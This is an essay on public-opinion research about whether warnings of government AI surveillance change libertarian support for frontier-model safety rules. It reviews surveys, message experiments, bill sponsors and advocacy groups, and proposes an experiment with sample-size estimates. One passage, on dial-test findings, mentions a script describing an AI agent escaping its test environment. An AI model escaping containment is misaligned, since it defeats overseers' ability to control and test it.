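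*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to measure support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, each on a scale from 1 to 7. People who trusted the government more tended to support slowing AI less, with a correlation of −0.28 using a simple question about trust. But they also tended to trust AI companies more and to see less risk in AI.

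After Bullock and colleagues adjusted for those attitudes and for demographics, the relationship reversed. People whose trust in government was one standard deviation higher were 0.16 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI and 0.12 more supportive of bans. The corresponding figures for perceived risk were much larger, at 0.49 and 0.59.

As a rough estimate from these numbers, a message about government surveillance that cut trust in government by half a standard deviation and changed nothing else would reduce support for slowing AI by 0.08 standard deviations, or about an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale. If the message also raised the perceived risk of AI by only a sixth of a standard deviation, the two effects would cancel out. A message that frightened people about AI itself would then increase support overall. A message that governments were dangerous and rogue machines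 were not might lower both trust and perceived risk, and both effects would reduce support.

The estimate treats correlations as causes, which they may not be. The measure of trust also fits libertarians badly, because two of its three questions concerned whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who fears an all-powerful state could therefore score as highly trusting. The simple question about trust is closer to what libertarians mean, and before the adjustments, trust on that question was associated with less support for slowing AI.

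The difference from Lundgren and Tallberg's result may also come from the questions. Almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", whatever they think of officials, but slowing or banning it would demand more of the government. If this explanation is right, distrust should reduce support for licensing and bans more than support for disclosure.

### Experiments with AI messages

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the argument that governments are the main AI danger changes people's support for frontier-model safety rules, though several have tested related messages.

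*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It tested a claim critics of AI safety campaigns often make, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024, the last with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about catastrophic AI risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms.

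The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had more participants.

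That is the best evidence that concern about one AI danger doesn't crowd out concern about another, but it comes from a test of a different message. The catastrophe headlines were about AI escaping human control, and the immediate harms were mostly ones that companies and careless users cause. The main test was whether fear of the distant danger reduced concern about the present one, while the surveillance message starts with a present danger. Sacks and Petti also tell readers that the other danger is exaggerated, which the headlines did not do. Even if people worry about both dangers, a senator with time for one AI bill may have to choose between them. A review of research, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that people's individual concerns don't settle which risks institutions fund or regulate.

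Moral reframing means defending a policy by appealing to the values of the people one wants to persuade. According to *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026), a 2019 review by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that people are more open to arguments based on their own moral values than to arguments based on the speaker's. For instance, advocates might appeal to loyalty and authority when addressing conservatives. By that logic, AI safety advocates should appeal to liberty when addressing libertarians.

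Reframing normally keeps the policy and changes the reason for it. For example, a reframed argument for disclosure would be "Publish safety plans so that no official or company can build a secret weapon against the public." The argument that "governments are the real danger" also changes the policy, because the obvious response is to restrict the government. Feinberg and Willer's finding therefore supports using the first argument to reach libertarians, but provides little evidence about the second.

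A 1997 experiment is closer to the subject because it concerned civil liberties. Researchers showed people news reports about a planned rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group. One version emphasised free speech and the other public safety, and people who saw the free speech version were more willing to allow the rally. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) notes that other researchers repeated the experiment in 2014 and checked whether participants were paying attention, since inattentive participants can hide an effect. The experiment suggests that people often hold several relevant values at once, and that a message can change which one they apply.

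Framing can also change support for AI regulation, even when the message is not about regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of 2,142 Americans about ways AI could help the environment. Those people became more optimistic about AI's environmental impact and less supportive of regulating AI. A message about one use of AI can evidently affect what people want done about AI as a whole. The prediction that concern spreads requires this, though the study found that reassurance spread, not concern.

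Campaigners' own message tests have mixed value as evidence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans different sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best and messages about human extinction worst. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. The 18 messages covered six themes, and government surveillance wasn't one of them. The method also ranks messages by how compelling people find them and doesn't measure whether they change anyone's view of a law.

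The most relevant commercial research is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July and August, the firm had groups of conservatives and liberals turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. The August script began with current worries, including privacy, then described OpenAI's agent escaping its test environment, and then future dangers, including people using AI to gain control over others. It ended with a list of government measures.

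Conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation after hearing this. They mistrusted bureaucracy and responded better to specific measures, such as incident reports and an off switch, than to "more regulation." Some liberals had doubts too, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Focus groups like these have few participants and no control group, so we can't tell how much of the reaction was due to the script. Still, if distrust mostly affects how much power people will give officials, the pattern fits Bullock and colleagues' result for bans and Lundgren and Tallberg's for regulation in general.

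### Who sponsors the surveillance bill

If fear of state surveillance leads people to support frontier-model safety rules, politicians who campaign against surveillance might be more likely than others to back those rules. The Government Surveillance Reform Act has ten known sponsors, four in the Senate (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*, 2026) and six in the House (BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, 2026).

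| Sponsor | Record on AI bills |
|---|---|
| Sen. Mike Lee, Republican | Co-sponsors the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors |
| Sen. Cynthia Lummis, Republican | Proposed shielding AI developers from some lawsuits if they published technical information about their models |
| Sen. Ron Wyden, Democrat | Has repeatedly proposed making companies assess the effects of automated decisions |
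| Sen. Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | Criticised Sacks's AI investments; leads none of the main frontier-model bills |
| Rep. Zoe Lofgren, Democrat | Opposed SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill in California, in 2024 |
| Reps. Warren Davidson and Michael Rulli, Republicans | Lead none of the main frontier-model bills |
| Reps. Sara Jacobs, Pramila Jayapal and Jerry Nadler, Democrats | Lead none of the main frontier-model bills |

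Lummis's and Lofgren's records bear most directly on frontier-model rules, and they differ. Lummis offered developers legal protection in return for disclosure, a bargain many libertarians could accept. Lofgren complained that SB 1047 focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms people could already see. She is one of Congress's leading opponents of warrantless surveillance, but her concern about the state evidently didn't lead her to support every rule for developers.

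Senator Lee wants police to get a warrant for chatbot logs, but he also supports the GUARD Act, which would make those logs easier to trace. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* explains that the bill, which isn't a frontier-model rule, would make chatbot companies verify every user's age, for example with a government identity document or biometric data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that this could link every conversation to a verified identity.

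The strictest frontier-model bill in the Senate is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced. It would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before release and, according to Reason, could lead to nationalisation. Neither senator is among the four sponsors of the surveillance bill, but this is weak evidence that distrust spreads. If two senators were chosen at random from the 100, there would be a 92 percent chance that neither was among those four.

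Votes are also little help in judging the argument's effect. All four senators were among the 99 who voted in July 2025 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill.

These records can't show that the message persuaded anyone. The sponsors chose the issue themselves, and they probably held their views before they heard any argument about AI. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an updated version of an earlier one. Politicians also sponsor bills to please constituents, repay colleagues or criticise a president, and a bill covers many subjects at once. Even if everyone who sponsored the surveillance bill also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, they might just favour constraining powerful institutions in general. It would be better evidence if a member of Congress who had opposed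 safety rules publicly changed position and gave fear of state AI as the reason, though that would apply to only one person.

### Advocacy groups that support both causes

Groups that worry about frontier AI have taken up surveillance reform. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants the government to have emergency powers over dangerous models, called the surveillance bill the best way to renew Section 702 in August 2026. Its analyst argued that AI had made reform more important because agencies could use it to analyse Americans' messages without a warrant. In March, the group's president, Brad Carson, had joined former defence and intelligence officials in asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

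The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that educates the public about advanced AI, uses the message most directly. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wrote in RealClearWire's *AI Surveillance Should Scare Both Democrats and Republicans* (2026), addressing every "liberal, conservative, or libertarian", that no fight for civil liberties mattered more than the one against the surveillance state. He described licence-plate cameras, predictive policing and the software company Palantir's work for federal agencies, but didn't ask for any rule on frontier models.

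The Foundation for American Innovation supports the same bill from a more market-friendly position. It presents the bill as a way to prevent power concentration and stresses that limiting government surveillance "doesn't require restricting AI progress". Someone could therefore accept its whole argument and still oppose every duty on developers.

These endorsements show that people who fear frontier AI can ally with people who fear the state. They are poor evidence that fear of the state leads people to support frontier-model safety rules, because privacy groups already opposed warrantless searches. EPIC (2026) says the bill contains reforms it had sought with a broad bipartisan coalition, and Demand Progress (2026) says it has been leading such a coalition. Better evidence would be a privacy or libertarian group coming to support a frontier-model rule because of what it had learned about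 state AI. The closest case is Cato's partial approval of the June federal draft, but Cato's reason was that clear rules would restrain officials' discretion.

Groups also choose their messages for strategic reasons. A safety organisation may talk about surveillance because it believes in the cause, because it hopes to recruit conservatives, or both. Nobody has measured whether the recruits then support safety rules.

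### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could answer the question with a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who sees the message. They would first have to find libertarians, using both the label and questions about the role of government, preferably some weeks beforehand so that the questions didn't prompt people to answer as libertarians. They would then assign each person to read one of four texts of similar length:

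1. A control text on an unrelated subject.
2. A report on how police and agencies use AI, with no mention of any other danger.
3. The same report, followed by the claim that governments and not rogue machines are the main AI danger.
4. The same report, followed by the claim that officials would use safety rules to gain more power of the same kind.

Comparing the second and third texts would show what the ranking of dangers adds to the facts about surveillance. The fourth text is closest to Sacks's argument, and the researchers could compare it with the second to see whether libertarians turn against regulators only when told to.

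All participants would then rate limits on state use of AI and, separately, each safety rule for frontier models, from disclosure and incident reports to pre-release approval and a ban. They would also rate their trust in the government and the risk of losing control of AI, to show which attitude had changed. Asking the same questions a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

The main obstacle to testing the argument's effect on libertarians is the number of participants needed. If half of the libertarians in the control group support a disclosure rule, researchers need about 1,570 libertarians in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points. If one recruit in ten is libertarian, they must screen ten times as many people.

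| Change from 50 percent | Libertarians per group | Recruits for two groups, if 1 in 10 is libertarian | Recruits for two groups, if 1 in 20 is libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 31,400 | about 62,800 |
| 10 points | about 390 | about 7,800 | about 15,600 |

Testing all four texts would double the number of recruits needed. Existing experiments include far too few libertarians. If one in ten of Hoes and Gilardi's 10,800 participants were libertarian, the study would have had about 1,080 libertarians, or 270 in each of four groups. With groups that small, an experiment can reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more. A survey company that had already asked its regular participants about their politics could invite the libertarians directly, which would save most of the cost.

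Inattention would increase the required sample size again. If a quarter of participants didn't read the text, a true effect of 5 points would look like 3.75, and the researchers would need about 2,800 libertarians in each group instead of 1,570. They could include questions to check who was reading, but they should ask these before the text or use the answers to adjust the whole estimate. Dropping people who failed a check given after the text could distort the comparison, because libertarians who disliked a text might be the ones who stopped reading it.

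The researchers should also publish a prediction for each rule in advance. The second text should raise support for most of the rules if concern spreads, but support should fall even for disclosure if distrust spreads. Support might also fall for pre-release approval and rise for disclosure, so a single question about "AI regulation" could show no change.
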